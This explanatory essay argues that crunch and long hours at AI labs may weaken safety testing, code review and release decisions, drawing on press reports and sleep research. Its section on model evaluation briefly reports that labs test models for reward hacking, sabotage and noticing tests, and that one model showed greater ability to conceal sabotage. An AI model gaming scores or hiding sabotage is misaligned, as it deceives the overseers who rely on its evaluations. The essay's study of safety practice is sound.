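# Crunch and "hardcore" work culture at AI labs as a source of safety risk

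## What crunch is and how it could make AI less safe

Crunch is a period of sustained overtime, well above 50 hours a week, to meet a release date. The word is most familiar from the video game industry. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, tend to call an intensive push before a launch a "sprint", a term that in ordinary software work means only a short planning cycle. In TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic describe working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "extremely hardcore" work is part of the corporate self-image.

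When tired developers at a game studio make mistakes, the usual result is a game that crashes. Mistakes at an AI lab could lead it to unknowingly release a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers, or one whose protective filters don't work. Work is safety-critical if an unnoticed error in it can have that kind of result. Crunch may make such errors more likely, but this is fairly hard to test, partly because the word covers several different things.

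### Hours, deadlines and the size of the pile

Niemelä mapped 36 studies of crunch in 2021 and found no consensus on what the term covers, according to the later review *Crunch in the Video Game Industry*. The hours also vary. *62% of Developers Indicate Their Job Involves Crunch Time* (2015), a release from the International Game Developers Association, reports that among surveyed developers who worked crunch, nearly half put in more than 60 hours a week and 17 percent more than 70. People in crunch usually have long hours, a fixed deadline and too much work, but any of these can occur without the others.

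Long hours matter because of fatigue, which has its most settled definition in aviation. *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, applies the definition to crews, and *What is fatigue?*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the UK CAA, gives a general form. They define fatigue as a bodily state in which a person can do less, mentally or physically, because of lost sleep, long time awake, the time on their body clock, or workload. The *Fatigue Management Guide for General Aviation Operators*, from ICAO, IBAC and Flight Safety Foundation, lists workload as one of four scientific principles, alongside the need for sleep, sleep loss and the body clock. Someone who slept eight hours can still tire by mid-afternoon if the day is hard enough.

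A fixed date creates time pressure, which means having less time for a task than doing it properly takes. A perfectly rested person can be under it. In a review of 102 papers, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, found two families of definition: one concerns a person's sense that time is scarce, the other the amount by which a project's schedule falls short of what the work needs. The second kind lends itself to arithmetic. One of the measures they collected is

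(estimated time − time allowed) ÷ estimated time.

Suppose a team expects its tests of a new model to take 20 working days of eight hours, but the launch date leaves only 12. The measure of time pressure is then (20 − 12) ÷ 20, or 40 percent. The team can fit in the same 160 hours of labour by working two six-day weeks of 80 hours each. This removes the time pressure on paper, but it tires the team, and longer hours can't speed up all of the work. A test that needs three days of computer time still needs three days, and outside testers set their own hours.

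Finally, workload is the amount of material a person must handle in a given time. *Developing an Integrated Evaluation Model for Physician Comprehensive Workload*, a study of doctors in China, separates objective workload, the quantity of tasks, from mental workload, the strain those tasks put on a person. *Lunar base agent-based modeling* quotes a similar definition from NASA, in which workload arises from the task, the circumstances and the operator's skill together. So forty bug reports are a lighter load for an engineer who has seen most of them before than for one in their second week on the job.

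The distinctions matter most when someone proposes a remedy. Capping weekly hours reduces fatigue but increases time pressure if the deadline stays the same. Moving the deadline back relieves time pressure but may do little for a reviewer whose queue grows faster than one person can read. Hiring eventually helps with the queue, but the reviewers who already have full queues must train the new hires.

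### From a trained model to a public release

Training produces a model, in effect a very large file of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Staff do several rounds of work on a model before it reaches the public, and labs arrange these rounds differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process that starts during research, when staff contain models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). They then run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and monitor the model closely while the company uses it internally. When the company releases the model to outsiders, it adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale, followed by incident response. Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, and announced the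 third version in February (Anthropic, 2026). The steps below are common to most labs in some form.

Staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The most serious ones test whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out because they gave poor instructions, allowed too few attempts or left out a tool. Labs use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out an ability. Everyone at the lab hopes for a low score, so a tester who forgot a tool has little reason to go back and check.

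They also test how the model tends to behave. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's tests and the reasons for releasing it, lists investigations of reward hacking (gaming a task's score instead of doing the task), the capacity for sabotage, and whether the model notices that it is being tested. Much of the evidence consists of transcripts, which are long records of what the model wrote and did. Someone has to choose which transcripts to read and decide what they mean, and the files don't show whether that person read a transcript closely or skimmed it.

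Safeguards are the measures that limit harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering certain inputs and outputs, and monitoring. Testers attack them to find gaps, but a filter can block every attack in testing and still do nothing in the product because an engineer connected it wrongly. The connection is ordinary software, which is usually protected by code review, where a colleague reads an engineer's proposed change, called a pull request, before the company accepts it. The log records that the colleague approved the change, but not whether they read all of it.

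The release decision draws on all of this. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's policy, evaluations come first, then internal feedback, then a determination by the Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff test several snapshots of the model along the way. The determination requires judgement. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some misaligned behaviours, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but concluded that none reached a level that affected its assessment. Whoever makes such a decision works largely from summaries. If a team cuts a test short and the summary omits this, the decision will not account for it.

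After release, staff watch for misuse, sort alerts and respond to incidents. These checks fail when a real alert goes unread among several hundred false ones, or when somebody closes it as a duplicate.

### Four links

The argument that crunch makes AI less safe has four links.

Tired people make more mistakes. The UK Civil Aviation Authority lists memory lapses, slower reactions, weaker judgement, a reduced ability to process information and a tendency to underestimate risk as effects of fatigue. Underestimating risk would matter a great deal when a lab is deciding whether to release a model. The size of these effects, and whether they carry over to desk work, need to be judged from the experiments on sleep.

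People short of time skip checks. Kuutila and colleagues describe an idea from scarcity research called tunnelling, in which a person without enough time favours near goals over distant ones. For example, a programmer might pick the quickest fix regardless of what it does to the software later. According to the same theory, scarcity can also make people concentrate and stop polishing what is already good enough. Some checks are unnecessary, and a lab loses nothing by dropping those under pressure. Skipped checks make AI less safe only if people also drop the ones that matter.

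Overloaded reviewers miss defects even when they are rested and have no deadline. Release schedules make this worse. Quality assurance is the last step before software is released, so it falls just before the most important deadlines and loses time to every earlier delay. Safety testing of a finished model comes at the same stage.

Crunch also drives experienced people to leave. This affects safety over several launches, while the other effects of crunch take only days. It also makes those effects worse, because each departure adds to the workload of those who stay and removes someone who could recognise a strange result.

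A tired mistake leads to an unsafe release only if it falls in a safety-critical task and every later check misses it. A lab with good overlapping checks could in principle catch many such mistakes, but the worry is that crunch weakens those checks in the same week.

In a hypothetical launch, a company plans to release a model on a Thursday. At one in the morning on Monday, an engineer in her fourth 85-hour week runs the hacking evaluation and forgets to give the model the tool it needs. The model scores low, and she records a pass. On Tuesday, the final version of the model arrives two days late. The testing lead is well rested but has time to repeat only half the tests, and reuses the old results for the rest, including the hacking score. On Wednesday, a reviewer with 60 pull requests waiting approves one that accidentally turns off a filter in long conversations. A colleague who had seen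 the same missing-tool mistake two launches earlier would have found the hacking score suspicious, but he resigned in the spring. The model is released on time on Thursday, with a system card that its writers wrongly believe is accurate.

### Why checking may suffer more than building

Nothing in that week looked like a failure. If the same engineer had made an equally careless mistake while building the model, she might well have found out by the next morning, because the program would have stopped, the training run would have crashed, or the demonstration would have failed in front of her manager. A mistake in checking the model usually produces no such signal, because a report that misses a warning sign looks the same as a report on a model that has none.

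Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain dangerous behaviour. Fresh reviewers who catch 90 percent of them would report 18, while exhausted reviewers who catch 60 percent would report 12. Because nobody at the lab knows the true figure is 20, the fall from 18 to 12 would make the model look safer to managers, even though only the reviewers' tiredness had changed.

Reviewers also face worse consequences for raising a false alarm than for missing a real problem. A false alarm two days before launch holds up dozens of colleagues, who will all know who raised it, while a reviewer who misses a problem may never hear of it. Managers who judge a sprint by its output could therefore sincerely conclude that crunch works, because they see the output but not the lost vigilance. Labs could measure that loss by planting known faults in the material under review and counting how many the reviewers find.

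The difference in feedback between product work and safety work is one of degree. Automated tests fail visibly and do not get tired, although people still choose which tests to run and whether to believe the results. Product work can also have hidden errors, such as a flaw in the training data that makes a model worse without causing a visible failure. Still, if crunch does harm safety work more than product work, this difference is the most likely reason.

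### What could count as evidence

Most of what the public knows about crunch at AI labs comes from testimony in the press. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned and wrote in the Atlantic in October 2026 that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary, as The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reported. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that inevitable human errors do no great harm. Testimony like his can show how the work is organised and what insiders fear, but it doesn't provide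 an error rate, and people who resign and write about it are not a random sample of staff. In both outlets' accounts, he criticises pace and lack of care but doesn't mention hours, so his testimony is evidence about time pressure more than fatigue.

Laboratory experiments are better at showing cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to a short or a long time limit, or to a night without sleep, and compare their work, so a difference between the groups comes from the condition. The Kuutila review lists time limits, harder tasks, and rewards for finishing early as the usual ways to create time pressure in such studies. An hour of this pressure may not resemble the sixth week of a launch push.

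Field studies observe real teams through surveys, project records or a researcher's presence in the office. They are more realistic than experiments, but researchers have less control over the conditions. Troubled projects tend to have both overtime and defects, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Of the 102 papers in the review, 12 were experiments, 12 were case studies and 12 drew on company data from several projects. The largest group, 19, built and evaluated something such as a simulation model, whose results depend on what its designers assumed about pressure.

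Incident reports are the most direct evidence because they describe failures that reached the world, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed. They are also prone to hindsight bias. Kuutila and colleagues excluded papers that introduced time pressure only afterwards, to explain a surprising result, and classed such explanations as anecdote. ICAO, IBAC and Flight Safety Foundation set a similar standard in aviation. An investigator who suspects fatigue has to establish both that the crew member was fatigued and that the person's decisions were consistent with fatigue. Establishing fatigue in an AI incident would require a record of how long the people involved had been working and how much they had slept.

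## What is known about working hours at AI labs

No AI lab publishes the hours its staff work. The public record consists of three press investigations, some social media posts by staff, a handful of job advertisements and one set of data on takeaway orders. Together these are fairly good evidence that some technical staff at the leading labs work far more than 50 hours a week, at least around launches. It is much less clear how many do, or whether they include the people who test models for danger.

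### xAI

Musk brought the phrase "extremely hardcore" to xAI from Twitter. In November 2022 he told Twitter's remaining employees to commit to that kind of culture or leave with severance pay, as Nolan recounts in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed* (2025). Toby Pohlen, a founding member of xAI, described on X in March 2026, shortly after leaving the company, how Musk used the phrase there, and Business Insider reported his account in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out*. At 1:30 a.m. on November 3, 2023, Musk texted the company's group chat that they would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. xAI had a half-finished user interface and a base model (one trained only to continue text) that staff had partly tuned into a chatbot. The team split up the tasks, and by the following evening the company had announced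 the chatbot, Grok.

Pohlen is a named witness, but he was writing more than two years later about something he is proud of. His post is good evidence that the push happened and weaker evidence of what everybody did during it. He describes "a day and a half of straight coding and shipping", and the article quotes nothing from him about testing, so it's unclear who checked the finished model, or when. According to the same article, employees describe 36-hour shifts and bets on speed with a Tesla Cybertruck as the prize. It also mentions many memes on X about xAI staff sleeping in tents at the office, which are evidence of the company's reputation but weaker evidence that staff actually sleep there.

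In March 2026, xAI engineer Giri Kuncoro posted at 5:30 a.m. that he had just closed his laptop after 19 hours of work and had "never felt more alive" (Bhattacharya, *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post*, 2026). He had joined less than two months earlier and called it his longest day there so far, so it was not his routine. It is still relevant to safety because he helps with production systems, where a mistake made late in such a shift could reach live users immediately.

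Other staff praise the atmosphere. NDTV's *What's It Like Inside Elon Musk's xAI Office?* quotes a post by Ayush Jaiswal, who works on Grok, saying that the Palo Alto office combined an "incredible amount of intensity" with no toxicity or politics. He and Kuncoro were probably sincere, but they posted under their own names, Kuncoro on a platform that Musk owns, and a colleague who hated the hours would have had good reason to keep quiet there.

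Employees who speak anonymously are less positive. Briefly's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup* describes a group chat that Musk ran at all hours and intensive "war rooms" he set up to speed up development. One employee called the result a constant "fire drill". The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Tech-Bro Grudge Is Driving His Company Into Turmoil* lists punishing hours among the reasons people were leaving Tesla and xAI. It also reports that current and former staff told the Financial Times that Musk's rivalry with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had intensified the grind.

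None of these accounts includes a weekly total. xAI probably has the strongest reputation for long hours of any major lab, but the detailed evidence covers only a few extreme days. A 19-hour day and a 36-hour push both involve serious loss of sleep, but they don't establish that staff regularly work 80 or 100 hours a week.

### OpenAI

OpenAI employees told Wired in mid-2025 that they worked up to 80 hours a week, according to Futurism. Windows Central's *Can OpenAI’s mandatory week-long break fend off Meta’s $100 million talent grab?* notes that they spoke anonymously, and neither article reports how many employees there were.

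OpenAI closed for a week in July 2025 so that its entire staff could "recharge", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button*. Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers very large sums to join it, and Gizmodo treated the break as a retreat in a fight over staff. One of OpenAI's research leads warned colleagues that Meta knew about the week off and would use it to press them into quick decisions. The break may have been meant to relieve exhaustion, to make people less inclined to leave, or quite possibly both. It is a rare case in which a lab's own action, rather than a worker's testimony, suggests that its staff were tired. Neither OpenAI nor Meta responded to Wired's requests for comment, according to TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’*.

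A former technical employee of OpenAI told the BBC that they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, according to an August 2026 report that TechSpot summarises. They described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. They now work at another AI start-up, where they put in 50 to 60 hours in an ordinary week and more during sprints. This account is more useful than a single large number because it separates ordinary weeks from sprints. The reviews also suggest why people might work such hours without anyone ordering them to.

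The former employee described going in on a Saturday or Sunday "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". If such weekend checks are typical, some of the checking at a lab happens when people are most tired. OpenAI did not respond to the BBC.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spoken publicly about working 90-hour weeks, according to InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Gizmodo's coverage. An executive's example can encourage employees to work long hours even if the company doesn't require them.

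### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft

The broadest claim about the industry comes from the Wall Street Journal. *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (Olsen and Bobrowsky, October 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. Several of the researchers compared the situation to war. The article cites people at Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI on how important they think their work is, but it doesn't give working hours for each company or the number of people asked about them. None of the three people it quotes at length says how many hours they work.

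Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said that he and his colleagues were "basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". He said the work was hard to schedule because nobody knows exactly what a model will do until it has been trained and tested, or even until it is in use. This unpredictability is a reason for long hours that has little to do with culture. If a training run produces a surprise a week before launch, somebody has to investigate it that week. The BBC's accounts of 90-hour sprints came from Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC either.

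At Google DeepMind, the researcher Madhavi Sewak told the Journal that "everyone is working all the time" and that there was no natural stopping point. In February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the people working on Gemini, the company's main family of models, that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, as Nolan reports. He also recommended being in the office at least every weekday. The 60-hour figure is a recommendation from a very powerful person and not a measurement, but it suggests that Google's leadership thought longer hours stop helping well short of 80 a week.

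The BBC's only named source on Google, Amin Shali, left the company in May 2026. He said internal engineering systems began to fail more often because Google had moved processing units and memory storage to AI projects, and that engineers who had no part in building AI models worked through the night to fix them. Google declined to comment.

Meta workers complained to the BBC about being forced onto AI teams as much as about their hours. A current and a former employee said colleagues called being moved onto these teams getting "drafted", and the former employee said anyone who refused had to quit. Workers described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they weren't working. Meta has reportedly softened the practice since, but it had already moved many people by then. A spokesperson declined to comment.

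Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, sparing TBD Lab, the group of new hires who develop its models. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing". If the amount of work stays the same, each remaining person has more to do.

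Microsoft's Aparna Chennapragada, its chief product officer for AI experiences, is the main dissenter among the executives. She described a "second shift" of extra work as a manager, but told the Journal that she steers employees towards using AI for enormous workloads: "That 24/7 is not you." Using AI this way has probably not shortened anyone's week so far. InternetUA cites a 2026 Harvard Business School study in which workers who finished tasks faster with AI often worked longer and took on more tasks. It also cites research by the AI Work Institute, in which some workers saved up to 11 hours a week with AI but spent about 6.5 of them setting up the tools and correcting errors.

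### Start-ups and the 996 schedule

The term 996, which comes from China's technology industry, means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours a week. In 2021 China's top court and labour ministry jointly declared the schedule illegal, as Nolan reports. Some American AI start-ups now ask for it openly. Rilla's job listings discourage applications from anyone who isn't excited about working roughly 70 hours a week in person, and its head of growth told Wired that nearly all of its 80 or so staff work 996. *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) lists several others, including Cognition, which makes a coding tool and expects more than 80 hours a week. The start-up Sonatic advertised a job that required on-site work seven days a week and offered free housing and a subscription to a dating service, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025).

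Orosz attributes much of this to money. He argues that few people would work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than they could earn in 40, but many would do it for one to three years if they could then leave with $10 million. Money may also partly explain why people at the big labs are willing to work long hours, as several of the researchers who spoke to the Journal had become very rich.

A job advertisement is firmer evidence than an anonymous quotation because the employer has put the expectation in writing, but it doesn't show how many hours people actually work. The start-ups also matter less for the most serious safety risks, because most of them aren't developing the most capable models. On Chinese AI labs, Nolan mentions DeepSeek only as a competitor that American companies fear. The 996 label describes the wider Chinese technology industry before the ruling and shouldn't be taken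 as a description of the hours at DeepSeek today.

### How far to trust the figures

Ten newsrooms have covered the long hours at AI labs, but only three of them, the Journal, the BBC and Wired, did the original reporting. Mint's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025) reprints the Journal's article, PYMNTS summarises it and Axios quotes it. TechSpot and InternetUA based their articles on the BBC's, and the four articles on OpenAI's week off are based on Wired's.

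Numbers also change as outlets repeat them. InternetUA gives 50 to 60 hours a week as a normal load at OpenAI. TechSpot says the former OpenAI employee works those hours at their new company, and gives a figure of at least 70 for OpenAI. Futurism's "up to 80 hours" becomes "often translating to 80" in Windows Central, which makes the maximum sound common.

People may also misjudge how long they work. Researchers who compared survey answers with time diaries, in which people record what they do during the day, have generally found that people who claim very long weeks overstate their hours, and that the overstatement grows with the number of hours claimed. This research covers the general workforce, not AI labs, but there are reasons to expect the same problem there. Batson told the Journal that his equivalent of social media is reading Anthropic's internal chat channels for colleagues' theories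 and experiments. Two honest people might disagree about whether an hour of that in the evening is work or leisure. Long hours also carry prestige in the industry. Some critics accuse 996 workers of showing off, and Pohlen, who admires hard work, has advised people never to work late just to be seen.

The arithmetic gives some reason for caution about the highest number. Someone who works 100 hours a week has 68 left. Seven hours of sleep a night takes 49 of those, which leaves less than three hours a day for meals, washing, travel and everything else. People can live like that for a while, particularly if their employer provides meals, but anyone who really works 100 hours a week for months either has almost no other life or is short of sleep.

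Launches also skew reports of working hours, because that is when reporters call and staff have stories to tell. Suppose an engineer works 55 hours in an ordinary week and 90 in a sprint week, with 12 sprint weeks a year. Her average is about 63 hours, so a headline about 90-hour weeks would be accurate about the sprints but overstate her average by more than 40%. For safety, though, the peak may matter more than the average, because the last checks before a release happen during the sprint.

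The only evidence that doesn't rely on people's own accounts of their hours comes from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. It found that corporate-card orders for delivery and takeaway from San Francisco restaurants between noon and midnight on Saturdays rose far more in 2025 than in previous years or in other American cities. This suggests that more people are working on Saturdays. However, the data cover only companies that use Ramp's cards, which may or may not include any of the big labs, and they measure meals rather than hours. Orders would also rise if employers became more generous about weekend lunches, even if nobody worked longer.

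The companies could settle much of this, since they presumably have building-access records and records of when engineers submit code. So far they have mostly declined to comment, which is routine for large companies and not an admission, but none has called the reported hours false.

Even if people who claim to work 90 hours a week overstate their hours and the true figure is a fifth lower, they are working 72, which is the full 996 schedule and well into crunch. Weeks of 60 to 70 hours are probably fairly common among technical staff at some leading labs, and a smaller group probably goes past 80 in sprints. The evidence for regular 100-hour weeks is poor.

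### Safety and evaluation staff

None of these reports gives hours for the people who run safety tests, build safeguards or review incidents. The Journal found that a relatively small subset of workers keeps the extreme pace, and that many of them improve the core models or build new abilities into products. They often keep working after many lower-paid colleagues have gone home. Axios interprets the same report as describing a small circle of sought-after, highly paid experts. Safety testers may be part of this group at some labs and not at others.

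Batson's account comes closest to evidence about safety work. He said that Anthropic's stated concern with building ethical AI motivates him to work hard, and that he and his colleagues are trying to increase their understanding of the models faster than the models change, which he believes they are doing. He compared the intensity to his time in a Covid-19 testing lab but gave no hours, and research on understanding models is a different job from testing a model before a launch deadline.

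The former xAI staff who have talked about safety complain about the company's priorities rather than its hours. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Tangermann reports in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* that others were frustrated by the company's carelessness about ethics. If they are right, shorter hours would not by themselves have produced the missing safety work.

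Some of the people Meta drafted did a kind of evaluation work, on teams that built infrastructure to measure how well models can do work that people normally do. The former employee who described the work said it had no clear endpoint. These evaluations measure a model's usefulness more than its danger, but the two kinds of measurement require overlapping skills. This is the clearest sign in the record that people who measure models work under the same conditions as the people who build them.

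Suppose instead that the builders go from 45 hours a week to 90 while the safety staff who test their work stay at 45. The builders are tired, so they produce only 50 percent more changes, but the safety staff must check them all in the same time as before. Long hours in one team can therefore weaken the checks in another, and a lab that surveyed only its safety staff about overtime would not find the problem.

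Some companies also have a role that resembles keeping watch. AI workers told the Journal that their employers appoint "captains", who monitor a model's outputs closely for a short rotation or oversee the development of a product for several weeks. Short rotations could limit fatigue, depending on how long they last, whether they run through the night and whether captains get time off afterwards. The Journal didn't report those details.

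## What long hours and lost sleep do to attention and judgement

Long hours damage people's work mainly by cutting into their sleep. Researchers have measured the effects of lost sleep for decades, but many of their experiments measure how quickly a volunteer in a laboratory presses a button. The evidence from real workplaces is less consistent, and in one hospital trial errors were more common with shorter shifts.

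### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The usual explanation of why people get sleepy is the two-process model, described in Borbély's *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (2022). One process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which keeps its daily rhythm whether or not the person has slept. According to *Treatise on an alternative perspective on the two-process model of sleep regulation*, the clock resists sleep most strongly in the afternoon and least in the early hours of the morning.

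*Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* uses one of the simplest forms of the model:

sleepiness = sleep pressure − body-clock term

Sleep pressure runs from 0 to 1. If it stands at H₀ when a person wakes up or falls asleep, then t hours later it stands at

1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2) if the person has been awake, or

H₀ × e^(−t/4.2) if the person has been asleep.

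Sleep pressure falls about four times faster than it builds, which is why eight hours of sleep can make up for 16 hours awake. The time constants, 18.2 hours for the rise and 4.2 hours for the fall, come from an experiment on eight people, so the numbers below are illustrations.

By these equations, an engineer who normally sleeps from midnight to 8 a.m. wakes with a sleep pressure of about 0.09 and goes to bed with 0.62. At 4 p.m. her sleep pressure is 0.42, and the body clock, which can raise or lower sleepiness by about 0.13, brings her sleepiness down to roughly 0.28. If she works through the night, her sleep pressure at 4 a.m. is 0.70 and the clock adds 0.13, so her sleepiness is about 0.83, three times the afternoon figure. The xAI engineer who closed his laptop at 5:30 a.m. after 19 hours of work was in much the same position.

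Experiments support the general picture. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, well-rested people performed steadily through a 16-hour day, while people tested early in the morning after 21 hours awake were less vigilant and slower to process information. But Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews 40 years of human experiments and describes findings that contradict the two-process model as well as findings that support it.

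The simple equations have a shortcoming that matters a great deal for crunch. They predict that if the engineer cuts her sleep from eight hours a night to four, her sleep pressure at bedtime will rise from 0.62 to about 0.77, with nearly all of the rise in the first three days. After that, they predict she will get no worse, however long the sprint goes on.

### Two weeks of short nights

People's performance keeps getting worse as short nights continue. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, and compared them with people who went without sleep for up to three nights. Some earlier studies had found little harm from short nights, but they had not kept participants in the laboratory, where researchers could prevent naps and coffee.

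The main test measured lapses, in which a person fails to respond to a signal in time. Among people allowed six hours of sleep or less a night, lapses increased over the two weeks, and by the end they performed as poorly as people who had missed up to two whole nights. Van Dongen and colleagues calculated that the best predictor of lapses was the total time a person had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours is awake for 18, a little over two hours too many. Even if no single day feels extreme, the excess reaches about 30 hours after two weeks.

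The volunteers were largely unaware of their decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first, then levelled off while their performance kept falling. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a summary of the paper, the ratings of the four-hour and six-hour groups rose at statistically indistinguishable rates, even though the four-hour group performed worse. Asking staff in the third week of a sprint whether they feel fit to continue is therefore a poor check, which is one argument for fixed limits on duty hours like those in aviation. Coffee may make this check even less reliable. In the driving experiment in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, sleep-deprived people who drank coffee said they felt less impaired, but their measured driving got even worse.

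Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people cope with sleep loss better than others, and that this difference is a stable trait. A founder may be right that he thrives on five hours of sleep a night, but his experience is a bad guide to what his staff can do. Companies that celebrate long hours probably also promote people who tolerate them well, so the managers who set the hours may be less affected by them than their staff.

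One long sleep after a sprint doesn't necessarily undo the effects of lost sleep. Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010), in *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction*, gave people four hours in bed for five nights and then a single recovery night of between zero and ten hours. After a longer recovery night, people were better able to stay awake and did mental work faster. Their vigilance did not follow the same pattern, according to *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*. Staff who feel productive again after one good night may still be worse than usual at spotting something rare.

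### Attention fails before reasoning

Sleep loss affects some kinds of mental work more than others. In *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance*, Williamson and Feyer (2000) compared its effects with those of alcohol. They kept 39 people awake for about 28 hours and tested them repeatedly on a set of computer tasks. On another day they gave them measured doses of alcohol, up to a blood concentration of about 0.1 percent, and repeated the tests. About half were long-haul truck drivers, and most of the others worked for the same haulage company or in army transport.

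On most of the tests, performance after 17 to 19 hours awake was as bad as at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in Australia. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because Williamson, Feyer and colleagues calculated the times only from participants whose scores fell that far. Their longer report on the experiment, *Development of Measures of Fatigue* (2000), shows that more than three-quarters of participants reached that point on several measures of speed, but only about 40 percent did on two measures of accuracy.

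The results for the separate tests are more useful than the comparison with alcohol because performance fell much more on some tests than on others. In the Mackworth clock test, people watch a monotonous display for occasional irregular signals. Between about 7 p.m. and 4 a.m., the average number of signals they detected fell from 12.0 to 7.0, and false alarms rose from 1.3 to 4.2. Over the same hours, their logical reasoning scores fell only from 23.6 correct answers to 22.5, and visual search barely changed. Alcohol made people less accurate at both logical reasoning and visual search.

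Lim and Dinges found the same pattern in their 2010 meta-analysis of 70 articles on going without sleep for up to two days. Sleep loss had a large effect on lapses of simple attention, but its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small and not statistically significant. Simple attention also suffered most in the smartphone tests described in *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*.

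One test from the Australian experiment suggests that tired people protect their accuracy by slowing down. Volunteers matching symbols to digits became about 15 percent slower overnight but made hardly any more mistakes. They could slow down because they set their own pace. On the Mackworth clock, a tired person who misses a signal can't go back to it. A tired engineer has time to read each result twice in a free week, but not two days before a launch.

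The finding on reasoning is only partly reassuring, because laboratory tests of reasoning tend to be short, fairly engaging and governed by clear rules. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults*, a review, reports that sleep loss harms attention more when the task is more mundane, affects creative thought more than rule-following, and makes people fall back on habits. Working out why a model scored strangely low on a test is closer to creative thought than to rule-following, because the researcher has to come up with the possible explanations.

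### Weekly hours, output and injuries

The sleep experiments control how long people sleep but do not directly test the effects of the working week. The best-known evidence on how working hours affect output comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed 122 weekly records of hours and output from four groups of workers, most of them women, whose weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

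Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at around 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56. Working on Sundays reduced weekly output by about 10 percent compared with the same number of hours over six days, so a 48-hour week with a day of rest yielded slightly more than a 70-hour week without one. In a later paper, *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel also looked at adjacent weeks, on the hypothesis that a long week leaves people too little time to recover before the next.

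Sergey Brin's 60-hour "sweet spot" is close to the peak in output, but these workers were making shells and most of them earned by the piece. There were also few observations above 63 hours, and Pencavel concludes only that output is not very sensitive to hours beyond 60. The data probably understate the harm, because people who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the records and patriotism may have kept the rest going. Still, the factory records count what people produced, and no AI lab has published such a count for its own staff.

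Long working hours are also associated with more injuries. For *The impact of overtime and long work hours on occupational injuries* (2005), Dembe and colleagues followed 10,793 Americans between 1987 and 2000. After adjusting for occupation, industry, age and other factors, they found injury rates 61 percent higher in jobs with overtime, 37 percent higher in jobs with days of at least 12 hours, and 23 percent higher in jobs with weeks of at least 60 hours.

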